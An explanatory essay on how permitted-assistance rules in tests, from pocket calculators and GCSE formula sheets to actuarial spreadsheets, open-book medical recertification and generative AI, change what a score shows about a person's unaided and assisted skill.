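# Changing rules on permitted help in tests, and what they mean for measuring human skill

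## Why tests restrict help, and what a score then means

Every test of skill has a rule about permitted assistance, meaning the tools, documents and human help that a test-taker may use. Examining bodies have revised these rules many times. In some examinations they banned calculators, formula sheets, reference books and spreadsheets and later allowed them, sometimes with limits and sometimes only for a time. They now have to decide about generative AI, which can write an essay, a program or a worked solution on request. Each revision changes what people can conclude from a score.

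A pupil multiplying 347 by 86 with a calculator gets 29,842 in a few seconds. On paper, she loses track of the carrying and gets it wrong, as she does with most sums of that size. An employer who will give her a calculator can rely on the calculator result, but a teacher who wants to know whether she has learned long multiplication needs the paper result. Both are accurate, but it would be misleading to report the calculator result as evidence that she has learned long multiplication, or the paper result as evidence of how well she would multiply at work.

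Even in her paper attempt she had a tool, a pencil, so "unaided" means something only if we say which tool is excluded. Here, unaided skill is what a person can do without a calculator.

### Target skill and supporting skill

The target skill is the skill an examiner wants to measure. To answer a question, test-takers nearly always need supporting skills as well, which are skills the examiner does not set out to measure, such as reading the instructions.

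Suppose pupils in a physics test must work out how far from the foot of a 31-metre cliff a ball lands if someone throws it horizontally from the top at 12.4 metres per second. The question is meant to test whether they see that the fall and the forward motion can be treated separately, and whether they can pick the right equation for each. The rest is a square root and a multiplication, which give about 31 metres. If pupils use a calculator for that arithmetic, they still have to do the physics themselves. In an arithmetic test, the same calculator would do everything the examiner wanted to assess.

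Allowing calculators can change which skills a test score reflects. Suppose a pupil sets up physics questions correctly with probability *s* and, independently, does the arithmetic correctly with probability *c*. Her expected score is *s* × *c* without a calculator, and *s* with one if it removes every arithmetic error. Suppose one pupil understands the physics well but calculates badly (*s* = 0.9, *c* = 0.6), and another is the reverse (*s* = 0.6, *c* = 0.9). Without calculators both score 54%, so the examiner can't tell them apart. With calculators they score 90% and 60%. On an arithmetic test with calculators, both would score close to 100%, even though the first pupil gets four in ten sums wrong on paper.

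In *Positioning Generative Artificial Intelligence in STEM Assessment*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same distinction to set out how an examiner can decide whether to allow AI. The examiner asks whether the test is meant to measure skill in working with AI or proficiency without it. If it is meant to measure proficiency without AI, the examiner may still allow AI to help with peripheral demands, such as routine computation or formatting, as long as that help does not supply the skill being tested. If the two cannot be separated, the examiner has to keep AI out. Gao, Chen and colleagues compare this limited help to using a calculator in a proof.

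That comparison works only for an AI tool that someone has deliberately restricted. A calculator cannot choose the equation, whereas a general-purpose chatbot chooses it and does the sum in one reply, so it replaces *s* and *c* together. Whether a skill counts as peripheral depends on what the examiner intends to conclude from the score, and the subject alone does not settle it. Gao and colleagues, for example, list routine procedural skills among the things worth testing without AI and routine computation among the things AI may take over, although the two overlap heavily.

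### Validity

Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test score. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a study of examination grades at a Norwegian university, follows current measurement theory in treating validity as a property of that conclusion, not of the test. For example, a pupil's score on an arithmetic test taken with a calculator is good evidence that she can use a calculator, but hardly any evidence that she can multiply.

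Measurement specialists recognise two standard ways for validity to fail, and Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe (2026) apply both to AI in *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)*. Both terms use "construct" to mean the target skill. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than that skill affects scores. This happens in the physics paper without calculators, where differences in arithmetic affect scores meant to measure physics. It also happens in a take-home essay when some students pay for a better AI model than others can afford. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out an essential part of the skill, as a spelling quiz would if a school used it to certify that pupils can write.

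Banning AI from an examination removes the differences in scores that come from who has the better model, but if people in the relevant job or course now work with AI, the ban may also remove part of the skill the test is meant to measure. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) makes this case for high-stakes English tests, which use unaided performance as evidence of readiness for academic study. It uses the term "construct drift" for the gap that opens when AI changes the abilities needed at university but the test stays the same, and it proposes giving every candidate the same controlled assistant, with fixed limits and a log of its use. The argument is conceptual, and it accepts that unaided scores remain meaningful. It applies most to tests used to judge how someone will manage in practice, and much less to a test of whether someone can follow a lecture in English.

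Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the limit on help should depend on the claim the examiner wants to make, not on a general preference for strictness or leniency. Anyone who treats assisted and unassisted scores as equivalent has to justify doing so. When the claim is about what a person can do alone, they hold that AI assistance removes the thing being measured rather than just making the measurement less precise. They also suggest that, before students sit a test, its designers try to meet the marking criteria with AI and without using the skill being tested. If they succeed, the task needs redesign.

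### Cheating as one threat to validity

Universities usually treat breaking rules about help as misconduct. Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity matters more than cheating*, argue that this emphasis is misplaced. They first note that cheating is hard to define. Institutions tend to define it by listing forbidden acts, but the lists disagree and need another entry for each new tool. Some scholars include reading a condensed study guide instead of the set text. With a long enough list, more than 90% of students count as cheats.

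Dawson and colleagues draw on a 2009 article by Mathieu Bouville to ask why cheating is wrong. The reason they accept is that after cheating, the score no longer shows what the student can do. This makes cheating a threat to validity, like a test format in which some disabled students cannot show what they know. They find two other reasons less convincing. One common reason is that cheating is unfair to other students, but where a course marks everyone against a fixed standard, one student's undeserved grade does not lower anyone else's, though it may reduce the value of the degree they share. The other is that cheats harm their own learning, but so do students who take part-time jobs or keep up hobbies at the expense of study, and nobody punishes them.

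An examiner who gives no credit for work of unknown authorship is assessing the work, not necessarily punishing anyone, because it provides no evidence of the student's skill. AI use becomes unacceptable when it threatens the test's validity. A high-stakes test that depends on students not using AI but cannot stop them is a poor test, even if most of them are honest.

If validity is the goal, a measure against cheating should make a test more valid overall, and some may not. Remote proctoring, in which software watches candidates through their webcams, can exclude students for whom it works poorly. An AI detector may identify some probable offenders but give examiners false confidence about the other candidates. Strict rules against collusion discourage students from discussing their work and seeking feedback, which most employers want them to do. A department that replaces a realistic take-home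 assignment with a high-security multiple-choice paper may know exactly who answered the questions but learn less about how well students have mastered the skill it teaches.

Dawson and colleagues make a conceptual argument, and they say the field has no accepted measure of how well anti-cheating methods work, so a university cannot tell from their article whether a given webcam system does more good than harm. The argument also depends on marking to a fixed standard. Where a test ranks candidates for a limited number of places, as entrance examinations and hiring tests do, one candidate's hidden help can deprive another of a place, and the complaint of unfairness regains most of its force. Even then, the examiner still has to work out what the scores show.

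### Performance with a tool, and what remains afterwards

Help can have lasting effects on a person as well as changing their score on the day. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, introduced the terms effects *with* a technology, for changes in performance while someone uses it, and effects *of* a technology, for changes that remain when the person works without it. Salomon (1998), in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, gave the example of a piano student who may play more rhythmically with a metronome but may or may not develop a better sense of rhythm.

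Tools differ in how much skill they tend to leave users with once the tool is gone. An essay published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, contrasts the abacus with the calculator, using Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive cognitive artifacts. The calculator is competitive. Its workings are hidden, and a user who loses it has no mental procedure to fall back on. Salomon and colleagues held that both sorts of effect also depend on whether the person engages mindfully with the machine.

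From here on, *A* is a person's performance on a set of tasks with a named tool, and *U* is the same person's unaided performance on the same or equivalent tasks. The effect with the tool is *A* − *U*, with both measured on the same date. The effect of the tool is the change in *U* over a period of use, minus the change in *U* among comparable people who didn't use it, because pupils also improve through lessons and age. Suppose a class's *A* rises from 60 to 85 over a term, while *U* stays at 50 both in that class and in a comparable class without the tool. The effect with the tool has grown from 10 points to 35, but the effect of the tool is zero.

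Neither quantity can be worked out from the other. In the physics example *A* equals *s* and *U* equals *s* × *c*, so an assisted score of 90% is compatible with any unaided score from 0 to 90%. If the tool can do the whole task, *A* may be little more than the tool's own score. Researchers, like teachers, can mistake assisted performance for learning. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies on how such tools affect student learning, which reported a gain of 0.7 standard deviations in academic performance. They think the figure probably reflects success on the immediate task. They define learning as the ability to retain a skill and transfer it independently, which only a later test without the tool can show. A single unaided test is not always enough either, since a student who crams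 may pass and then forget the material within weeks.

Inferring *A* from *U* is no safer, because using a tool well is also a skill. *Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993) argues against the "fingertip effect", its name for the belief that people will exploit a tool more or less automatically once they have it. Students with word processors, for example, mostly corrected spelling and style and hardly changed the structure of their texts, whereas experienced writers did rework the structure. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), 667 people solved reasoning problems with and without AI, and the study found that ability alone and ability with AI were separately identifiable traits. People who were good at inferring what others know did better with the AI, but no better on their own.

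The two traits are still related. In that experiment, the most able people also did best overall with AI, while the less able gained most from it. So *U* gives some information about *A* across a group, but much less about a particular person. The experiment used GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B, both far behind current systems. With a model that solves every problem in the set, the differences in *A* might largely disappear.

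Assisted and unassisted scores can show different gains as well as different levels. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, mainly the seniors benefited, and the juniors showed no average gain. A firm that judged learning by the assisted drafts would have misidentified which group had learned.

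Perkins questions why *U* should matter. A student's well-kept notebook on the year 1066 holds part of what the student has learned, and if the student can find an idea in it quickly, it makes little difference whether the idea is in the notebook or in the student's head. Perkins calls the student with the notebook the "person-plus" and the student without it the "person-solo". Schools let pupils study with books and encyclopedias and then test them with pencil and paper, which is unlike most of the life they are preparing for. This is a strong argument for measuring *A*. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a compatible position from recent work on AI, arguing that a secure task establishes unaided ability, an open task establishes the quality of work done with the available tools, and an institution may need both. But the notebook only stores what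 the student wrote. A tool is a weaker substitute for memory when it is unavailable, and weaker still when it produces the answer and somebody has to judge whether the answer is right.

Supervising an AI system is that last case. A supervisor has to check the system's work and be able to correct it, reject it or stop the system, and may need skills that the system now uses for them. Riva and colleagues point out that people and AI together can perform better while the human abilities needed to supervise or replace the AI weaken. Measuring *A* alone would show only the improvement.

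## How calculators and formula sheets entered school examinations

Examiners have been revising their rules on pocket calculators since the devices became cheap in the mid-1970s. Some examinations banned calculators and later required them, others allowed them and later stopped, and many now have one paper with a calculator and one without. People who want AI in schools often cite this history as an example of a groundless panic. Everill (2025) disputes that reading in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*. Whether she is right depends on what examiners allowed and under what conditions.

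### Cheap calculators and the first arguments

The first pocket calculators cost hundreds of dollars. In the mid-1970s *Time* magazine reported that simple models sold for under $20 and estimated 1974 sales at about 12 million. By early 1976 the basic model cost less than $10, according to *Minicalculators in our Schools 1975* (1976), a notice in a Canadian teachers' journal.

In the United States, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) backed calculators early. In September 1974 its board recommended them as a classroom aid, to reinforce learning and motivate pupils. A year later it approved nine uses, such as checking answers and solving problems that took too long on paper, but none concerned tests. Also in 1975, the National Advisory Committee on Mathematical Education suggested that pupils from eighth grade, at about age 13, should have calculators for both classwork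 and exams, according to EdTech Magazine (2016).

Opinion was more cautious than these recommendations. In October 1974 NCTM's journal surveyed teachers, mathematicians and laypeople on seven propositions, and *Calculators in the Classroom* (1977), from the Mathematics Council of the Alberta Teachers' Association, reprinted the results. Almost all respondents (96%) agreed that calculators would motivate pupils by letting classes work on more realistic problems. But 84% thought that many workers and consumers still needed speed and accuracy in arithmetic, and 72% opposed giving every seventh-grader a calculator to use throughout secondary school. The journal gave no sample size, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

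Supporters pointed out that pupils already had calculators at home, where schools could not police them. Everill quotes an administrator in the Princeton school district who worried in 1976 that schools would avoid the question "because the kid has them anyway". As calculators shrank, they became harder to police in class too. In *Living in a Mathematical World*, Countryman and Wilson (1991), two teachers at a Philadelphia school, mentioned wristwatch calculators when explaining why they no longer barred calculators from parts of their tests.

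Another argument was that work had changed. Few adults still did long sums on paper, and in 1989 NCTM wrote that businesses no longer wanted people with "shopkeeper" arithmetic.

Supporters also thought that arithmetic was crowding out the rest of mathematics. Joseph Hohlfeld, an Iowa educator who contributed to the 1977 Alberta collection, described a common lesson on π. Pupils measured the circumference and diameter of several round objects and divided the first by the second, which should have given the same number every time. But they made so many division mistakes that teachers struggled to convince them the number was constant. With calculators, they could check their measurements and see the pattern. David Pagni, a professor of education, thought a class could easily spend six weeks of a year on one basic operation, and that doing less long division might free four of those weeks,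 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*.

Opponents expected basic skills to decay and noted that people do not always have a calculator with them. The Scottish Central Committee on Mathematics, in a 1977 paper that the Alberta collection also reprinted, accepted that habitual use would probably erode skill in computation. It asked why nobody had worried much about logarithm tables and slide rules, which schools had allowed for years and which ought to have the same effect. It answered that those aids are hard to use. To multiply 7 by 9 with logarithms, a child has to look up two numbers, add 0.845 and 0.954, look up the result, and then work out whether the answer is 6.3, 63 or 630. Only pupils who already understood arithmetic could manage this, whereas a calculator gives 63 to a child who knows nothing about multiplication.

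The committee therefore wanted calculators for senior pupils, and for other pupils only once they had reached a good standard of arithmetic. It was willing to let long multiplication and division decline. But it thought it would be "quite disastrous" if pupils could not answer 8 × 6 from memory, and it wanted more practice in estimation, so that pupils would know before using a calculator that 19.35 × 21.77 is close to 400.

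The committee also considered whether pupils who owned calculators had an unfair advantage in examinations. It thought they had some advantage, because calculators saved time that they could spend checking their work, but that success depended far more on knowing which calculation to do. Since a simple calculator cost between £6 and £10, the committee preferred supplying calculators to pupils who lacked them over banning them for everyone.

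### From the classroom into American tests

NCTM's *Agenda for Action* (1980) called for calculators and computers at every grade level, but accepted that young children should spend a significant part of their lessons learning number skills without a calculator. In 1986, NCTM asked that all students be able to use calculators in examinations as well as in class.

Connecticut became the first state to require calculators in standardised tests, also in 1986, according to EdTech Magazine. Rothman (1987), in *In 'Bold Stroke,' Chicago To Issue Calculators to All 4th-8th Graders*, reported that Connecticut's education department had distributed calculators to eighth-graders for the test.

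Rothman wrote mainly about Chicago, which planned to give calculators to all 200,000 pupils in grades 4 to 8 at almost $10 each. The city based its new curriculum largely on a report from the second international mathematics study, which criticised American schools for organising mathematics around arithmetic. John Saxon, a textbook publisher who had led a protest at NCTM's 1986 meeting, called the plan irresponsible. He said that Japanese pupils had far outperformed Americans in the same study and did not use calculators in class. This comparison could not settle the dispute, because Japanese and American schools also differed in many other ways.

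Officials were divided too. When NCTM asked the state school chiefs to endorse its 1986 position, they held the longest debate of their 1988 meeting, Mathis (1988) reports in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say*. West Virginia's superintendent suggested that students should master basic computation first. The chiefs eventually backed NCTM but added that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills".

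In 1989 NCTM published national standards that called for calculators to be available to all students at all times, starting in kindergarten. That year the National Research Council also urged schools to use calculators more, a proposal that *Academy Urges Nation To 'Wake Up' And Revamp Mathematics Education* (Rothman, 1989) described as controversial. Most classrooms were far from following either recommendation. In a national survey from about this time, 2% of fourth graders and 34% of eighth graders had teachers who let them use calculators in tests, according to NCES's *Calculators and Computers*.

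College admissions tests had more influence than any recommendation, because schools prepare pupils for them. On 31 October 1990 the College Board, which runs the SAT, announced that students could use calculators in its mathematics section from spring 1994. *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring '94 Test* (Pitsch, 1990) reported that doubts about calculators, along with a dispute over a compulsory essay, had helped to delay the decision in September. Under the same revision, students would work out their own answers to about a fifth of the mathematics questions instead of choosing from a list.

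Harvard president Derek Bok, who co-chaired the group that recommended the changes, said they should "send positive signals to our schools", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Major Changes Adopted in SAT College Exam*. Rules on permitted help affect what a score means, but Bok also wanted the changes to affect what teachers taught. Measuring skill and improving teaching can conflict, because the rule that encourages the best lessons may not give the clearest evidence of a student's skill.

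Some educators objected that poorer students might not be able to afford even a cheap calculator or know how to use one. Countryman and Wilson replied that requiring calculators was the fairest rule, because school districts would then have to provide them, as they do safe sports equipment. Merely permitting them would give an advantage to families who could afford one. According to HuffPost's *The Common High-School Tool That's Banned In College*, the College Board began requiring graphing calculators in 1995 for its Advanced Placement calculus examinations, which high-school students take for college credit. These calculators draw the graph of a function from its formula.

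NCTM later softened its language. In its 2000 standards, it asked for both basic skills and the more abstract work that calculators make easier, and left teachers to decide how to combine them. Its president at the time, Stiff, quoted the new principle that technology should not replace "basic understandings and intuitions". By 2005, after years of criticism from parents, academics and some teachers, the council was stressing a "balance" between calculators and paper-and-pencil work (Cavanagh, 2005, *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms*).

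### How examiners limited the calculator

Most examiners who allowed calculators limited which ones pupils could use or on which questions. Many divided the test into parts with and without calculators. Chicago planned quarterly tests of computation without calculators and of more complex skills with them. England added a non-calculator paper to its mathematics test for 11-year-olds in 1996. According to Spencer's *Calculators rejected for some tests*, an official evaluation of the previous year's test had found that pupils did not always use calculators effectively and were often unsure when they were allowed to use them. In the United States, the two groups of states that developed tests for the Common Core curriculum in the 2010s planned to bar most pupils in grades 3 to 5 from using calculators and to have sections with and without them from grade 6, according to The Hechinger Report's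 *Calculator use on exams to shift with common core*.

A split test gives the examiner separate evidence about arithmetic and problem solving, but only if the two marks stay separate, because a single total doesn't show which of the two a pupil is good at.

Examiners can also write questions on which a calculator helps very little. They can use easy numbers, as textbook writers had long done by setting cube root problems with 8, 27, 64 or 125 to keep the arithmetic from getting in the way. These roots are easy to find without a calculator. Examiners can also ask about something other than a calculation, such as whether the sum of two odd numbers is always even, or require judgement about the result. Countryman and Wilson, for example, ask how many 29-seat buses a school needs for 391 pupils. A calculator shows 13.48, which pupils must round up to 14.

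Adding calculators to a test without rewriting it can make some questions useless. In the late 1990s California State University decided to allow them in its mathematics placement examination to make it more like the SAT. Part of the examination covered simple arithmetic, such as multiplying 7/16 by 24. David Klein, a mathematics professor at the university, told the Los Angeles Times that allowing calculators made no sense given the content of the test (*Recalculating the Standards of Math Instruction*). He was surely right about the fractions question, because the university wanted to know which students needed help with basic mathematics, and a student who does not understand fractions can get 10.5 with a calculator.

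Calculators also acquired new functions. In the 1974 survey, one respondent defended teaching computation by asking which electronic calculator helped to factor trinomials. None did then, but some later models have a computer algebra system, software that manipulates symbols as well as numbers. Given x² − 5x + 6, it returns (x − 2)(x − 3). The ACT, the SAT's main rival, has long barred calculators with this software because it does the work that an algebra test is meant to assess. Other examining bodies publish lists of approved models, so invigilators do not have to check what each machine can do.

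Computer-based tests allow tighter control because the examiner can supply the calculator. The digital SAT, which replaced the paper test in the United States in 2024, has a graphing calculator built into the testing software, and students may use it on every mathematics question. The built-in calculator removes most of the old problem of unequal access. The digital test also dropped the no-calculator section that the paper SAT had included since 2016.

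### England takes calculators away from 11-year-olds

England, by contrast, moved towards restricting calculators. After 1996, its 11-year-olds sat one mathematics paper with a calculator and one without. *Pupils plus calculators equal big nothing*, an early report in Tes, found that most of them used pencil and paper instead of the calculator, even in the test paper designed for it. In November 2012 Elizabeth Truss, then an education minister, announced that the government would ban calculators from these tests from 2014.

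Truss argued that pupils who relied on calculators missed the grounding in arithmetic they needed later. She told BBC News (*Government bans calculators from primary maths tests*) that removing calculators from the test would also reduce dependence on them in the classroom "for the most basic sums". Bok had made the same kind of argument for allowing calculators in the SAT.

The government's main statistic came from a 2007 international study. In England, 98% of ten-year-olds were allowed to use calculators in mathematics lessons, compared with an international average of 46%, according to WiredGov's *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds* (2012). The statistic doesn't measure how often pupils used calculators or for what. Tes had mentioned unpublished official research from 1996 which found that primary classes hardly used them, though this research was old by the time of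 the ban.

Teaching unions objected. Christine Blower of the National Union of Teachers said that choosing the right tool for a problem was itself a skill, and that pupils would arrive at secondary school without it. Russell Hobby of the National Association of Head Teachers was less worried, provided that the government adapted the design and marking of the tests to the new conditions. His condition was reasonable. Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests* gives a sample question from the calculator paper, in which Dev sells 23 tickets at £2.75 each and pupils have to find how much he collects. Without a calculator, the question also tests long multiplication.

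At first, the ban covered only levels 3 to 5, where most pupils were. The separate level 6 test for high achievers still included a calculator paper in 2014, according to the Standards and Testing Agency's *Key stage 2, level 6, 2014 mathematics tests* (2014). This exception fitted Truss's view that pupils should master arithmetic before they use a calculator. New tests followed in 2016, with one paper on arithmetic and two on reasoning, according to the UK government's *2016 national curriculum tests*.

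### Formula sheets in GCSE examinations

A few years later England relaxed a different rule for the GCSE examinations that pupils take at about 16. Before the change, candidates in physics and combined science had a sheet with the more complex equations but had to memorise another 18 to 23, depending on the subject, the syllabus and the level of the paper. In mathematics the examiners supplied some formulae, such as those for the volume of a cone or a sphere, and pupils had to know the others. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, sets out these requirements in its consultation *Proposed changes to the assessment of mathematics, physics and combined science GCSEs* (2026).

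The Department for Education dropped the memorisation requirement for 2022 because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted schooling. Ofqual then required the examination boards to provide a formula sheet in mathematics and a full equation sheet in the sciences. The government extended the concession to 2023, then 2024, then 2025–2027. In February 2026 it decided to keep the concession for as long as the current GCSEs last.

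Ofqual consulted on formula sheets for GCSE mathematics and science in March 2026 and received 2,182 responses, of which 91.7% supported the mathematics sheet and 93% the science sheet. In May Ofqual confirmed that exam boards must provide the sheets from 2028 until the current GCSEs end, which it expects in 2030 or 2031, apart from resits. It has not decided whether the replacement GCSEs will have sheets, and the government is still considering whether pupils taking those should have to memorise each formula.

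By 2026 the reasons for providing the sheets had changed and no longer depended on the pandemic. Kenney reports in *Exam aids for maths and science GCSE exams to continue* that many respondents said the sheets let pupils concentrate on applying their knowledge, and that people can look formulas up in real life. Others mentioned stress and pupils with special educational needs, though Ofqual had also heard that some of those pupils found the sheets confusing. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure what teachers or parents in general think.

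Ofqual reported no evidence that the examinations had worked less well with the sheets, but the science papers no longer test whether pupils can recall the equations, only whether they can use them. The department, which decides what pupils must know, had removed recall from the target skill, so the sheet no longer gives away anything that the examination is supposed to measure. To keep it that way, Ofqual told boards not to set questions that pupils can answer just by copying from the sheet. A question that asks for the equation linking force, mass and acceleration would break this rule, but a question that asks for the force needed to accelerate a 1,200-kilogram car at 2.5 metres per second squared would not, because the pupil still has to choose the equation and use it to get 3,000 newtons.

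### Did history vindicate the calculator?

Everill thinks that people who draw comfort from the calculator's success are showing what she calls survivorship bias. They assume that the technology lasted because it was the best one and its critics were wrong. She follows the economist Dominique Foray in holding that adoption depends on a sequence of choices, many driven by chance, that later make one technology look like the natural winner.

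Everill's main example is the TI-84 Plus, a graphing calculator that Texas Instruments introduced in 2004. Hewlett-Packard and Casio had entered the market first, but Texas Instruments built relationships with teachers and textbook companies and helped produce lessons and training. It found that teachers did not want calculators to improve as fast as computers did, partly because they would have to keep rewriting their lessons, so it changed the calculator's abilities little. Everill argues that the TI-84 survived because it was limited. Examiners know what it can do, and they can allow it in a room where they forbid the internet and AI.

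Chance and commerce better explain why American pupils use the TI-84 than why they use calculators at all. Connecticut, the College Board and England's examiners had all admitted calculators before the TI-84 existed, and prices were falling whichever company sold the most. Cheap calculators would probably have reached examinations in some form without Texas Instruments. Chance had more influence on the details of the rules. For example, GCSE pupils have a full equation sheet because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and few people wanted to take it away once teachers had got used to it.

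Everill's claim about frozen abilities is better supported. Approved lists, bans on algebra software and built-in calculators all fix what the machine can do before the examiner writes the questions. The digital SAT supports this claim but weakens the commercial part of her story, since a student no longer needs to buy a Texas Instruments calculator to take the test.

The critics of calculators also won more than the usual account suggests. Many had asked that children learn arithmetic first and that schools keep testing it without a machine, and most of the systems described here adopted some version of that. Many critics in universities never accepted calculators in examinations. HuffPost cites a 2010 survey by the Mathematical Association of America in which nearly half of first-semester calculus instructors banned graphing calculators from their examinations, so a student could go from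 a school examination that required one to a college course that forbade it. The spread of calculators does not show that they did no harm, and only studies of learning can establish whether arithmetic declined.

The history does support a narrower claim, that schools can allow a powerful tool if they know what it does and keep some work free of it. Everill doubts that AI meets the first condition, because the technology keeps changing while companies push it into homework. An examiner who set questions for the TI-84 in September could be sure the calculator would do nothing new by June, but no one can be sure of that with a general-purpose AI model unless the examiner supplies a fixed version.

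## Reference books, software and instruments in professional examinations

Passing a professional examination lets someone do a job, so examiners have a stronger reason than schools to allow the tools of that job. They also have more reason to worry about candidates who could not manage without those tools. The Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS) has been adjusting its rules to address this problem for more than forty years. It examines actuaries in property and casualty insurance, who estimate what future claims will cost and what an insurer should charge.

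### Actuaries, from pencil to spreadsheet

End's *Significant Moments in the History of Calculators on CAS Exams* lists the society's calculator rules year by year, mostly without giving reasons. The CAS did not allow calculators until 1982, when it permitted them in Parts 5 to 10. By 1984 it allowed them in every part. Candidates brought their own calculators, which had to be portable, battery-powered and non-programmable.

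A small problem shows which skills each rule took out of the test. An annuity is a series of equal payments at regular intervals. Suppose a candidate has to find what ten yearly payments of $1,000 are worth today, at 5% interest, if the first payment comes in a year. The formula is

1,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.05

and the answer is $7,721.73. Before 1982 the candidate had to recognise the annuity, know the formula and do the arithmetic without a calculator. The 1982 rule removed most of the arithmetic. Knowledge of the formula stayed in the test, because candidates could not bring a machine that they had programmed with it.

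Some calculators, however, had the annuity formula built in, so the user only had to enter the number of payments, the interest rate and the amount to get the value. In 1988 the CAS barred these annuity functions from Parts 4 to 10. A year later it "highly recommended" a calculator with a key for powers, which saves the candidate from repeatedly multiplying 1.05 by itself but does not supply the formula. The society was apparently willing to let calculators do the arithmetic as long as candidates still had to know the actuarial mathematics.

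The CAS lifted its ban on annuity functions in 1992. Candidates with the right calculator no longer needed the formula for a standard annuity, but they still had to recognize that the payments formed one, choose the interest rate and notice when the payments began. The ten payments are worth $8,107.82 if the first is due today instead of in a year, and candidates had to work out from the question which case applied. End gives no reason for lifting the ban. In the same year, the CAS first accepted the calculator sold by the Society of Actuaries (SOA), another American actuarial body with which it ran some examinations jointly. The CAS may have dropped the ban for convenience, so that candidates could use one calculator for both societies' examinations.

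In 1995 the SOA's calculator became the only one candidates could use. This removed any advantage from owning a better machine and made checking simple, without taking any further actuarial skill out of the test. Supervisors kept spares, but only for candidates whose own calculators had broken down. Two years later the CAS allowed two models in its own examinations, and the list later grew. Enforcement also became stricter. From 2001, candidates with one newly approved model had to show the proctor a screen reading "MEM CLEARED", and from 2003 anyone with an unauthorised calculator risked disqualification.

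The largest change came in May 2018, when the CAS moved Exam 5 from paper to Excel and excluded calculators from it. Candidates worked on their own computers while proctors watched by webcam. In a newsletter for candidates, CAS (2017) explained that the new format would be closer to an actuary's daily work and would reduce time pressure, writing cramp and illegible handwriting. The questions were the same ones the society would have set on paper. With Excel, candidates no longer had to key in each sum correctly, and those who understood a calculation could copy it down a column of figures instead of repeating it. But they now had to know how to use a spreadsheet, a supporting skill that the paper examination had not required.

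The examiners had usually set the pass mark a little lower to allow for calculator errors. Manuel reports in *TBE Post-Mortem* that they removed this allowance for the Excel examination, which raised the pass mark. A candidate who made no slips on paper therefore needed a higher mark to pass in Excel, although the questions were no harder.

The secure browser failed on some company laptops, and the CAS withdrew its recommendation of Chromebooks after finding that they would not work either. One candidate Manuel interviewed took 14 hours to get through the examination. The CAS arranged a second sitting with proctors in the room, which went much better, and in July it suspended the format. The candidates Manuel interviewed still preferred Excel to paper.

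Calculators have since come back. According to CAS's *Candidate Know Before You Go*, candidates now sit the examinations at commercial test centres, which supply a spreadsheet, and may also bring an approved calculator. Any tables they need appear on screen. Since spring 2024 the spreadsheet has had a toolbar that CAS (2024) describes as closer to everyday software. The society treats spreadsheet fluency as a supporting skill. Candidates can get full marks without knowing any particular formula, and the question explains how to use any function that would help. But CAS acknowledges in its *Candidate FAQ* (2025) that knowing a formula may make a calculation quicker, which matters in a four-hour examination.

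Steve Armstrong, who was head of admissions until the end of 2017, told the newsletter that he expected most CAS examinations to be open book within five years, with a few long tasks such as preparing a rate filing that a regulator could approve. Candidates still may not take books or notes into the test centre. The nearest thing to his prediction is a predictive modelling project, compulsory for new associates since November 2025, which candidates complete over two weeks wherever they like. When it began, they could search the web and ask colleagues general questions, but CAS (2024) forbade them to share the instructions or the data with any AI system. The much longer rule for 2026 allows candidates to use generative AI to learn about general concepts, but not to interpret the business problem, analyse the data, draft or improve the report, or check the work. The earlier rule mainly protected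 the society's materials, whereas the new one lists the skills that candidates must supply themselves. Nobody watches candidates do the project, so the CAS relies on a signed statement.

### Physicians and the open book

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies specialists in adult medicine and requires them to show periodically that their knowledge is current. In 2018 it began letting doctors consult UpToDate, an online summary of medical evidence, during recertification tests. Doctors had asked for open-book examinations, and 90% of respondents to a survey that followed ABIM's own research said they used UpToDate in practice (ABIM, 2017).

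That research, *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics* (Lipner, Brossman and colleagues, 2017), was a randomised trial in which 825 physicians took the same examination with or without UpToDate, and with either the usual time or extra time. Doctors with UpToDate averaged 110 seconds per question and the others 79, a difference of about half an hour over 60 questions. Discrimination, the usual index of how well questions separate strong candidates from weak ones, was slightly higher with UpToDate, at 0.39 compared with 0.34. A statistical analysis found that the examination measured the same single factor in both conditions, so it had not turned into a test of looking things up.

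One plausible explanation, which the trial did not test, is that a reference work helps a knowledgeable doctor who has forgotten something more than it helps a doctor who does not know what to search for. Three of the trial's four authors worked for ABIM, which already intended to use outside resources in its examinations and saw UpToDate as a potential supplier. Randomisation makes the comparison fairly trustworthy, but the result covers only one reference work and doctors who volunteered.

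ABIM (2017) expected open-book access to have little effect on its pass rate. But scores rose clearly in another American recertification examination, for a medical subspecialty. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification Examination* (2018) analysed the results of 546 physicians. After adjustment for performance in their first certification examination, those who could consult references averaged 534 and those who could not averaged 473. Doctors with references were also about 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left. For some of them, the examination may therefore have tested time management instead of memory.

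Neither study checked whether open-book or closed-book scores better predict how doctors treat patients. Lipner said in ABIM's announcement that doctors' knowledge still mattered when they had UpToDate and "may be correlated with better patient care", but the trial did not measure patient care.

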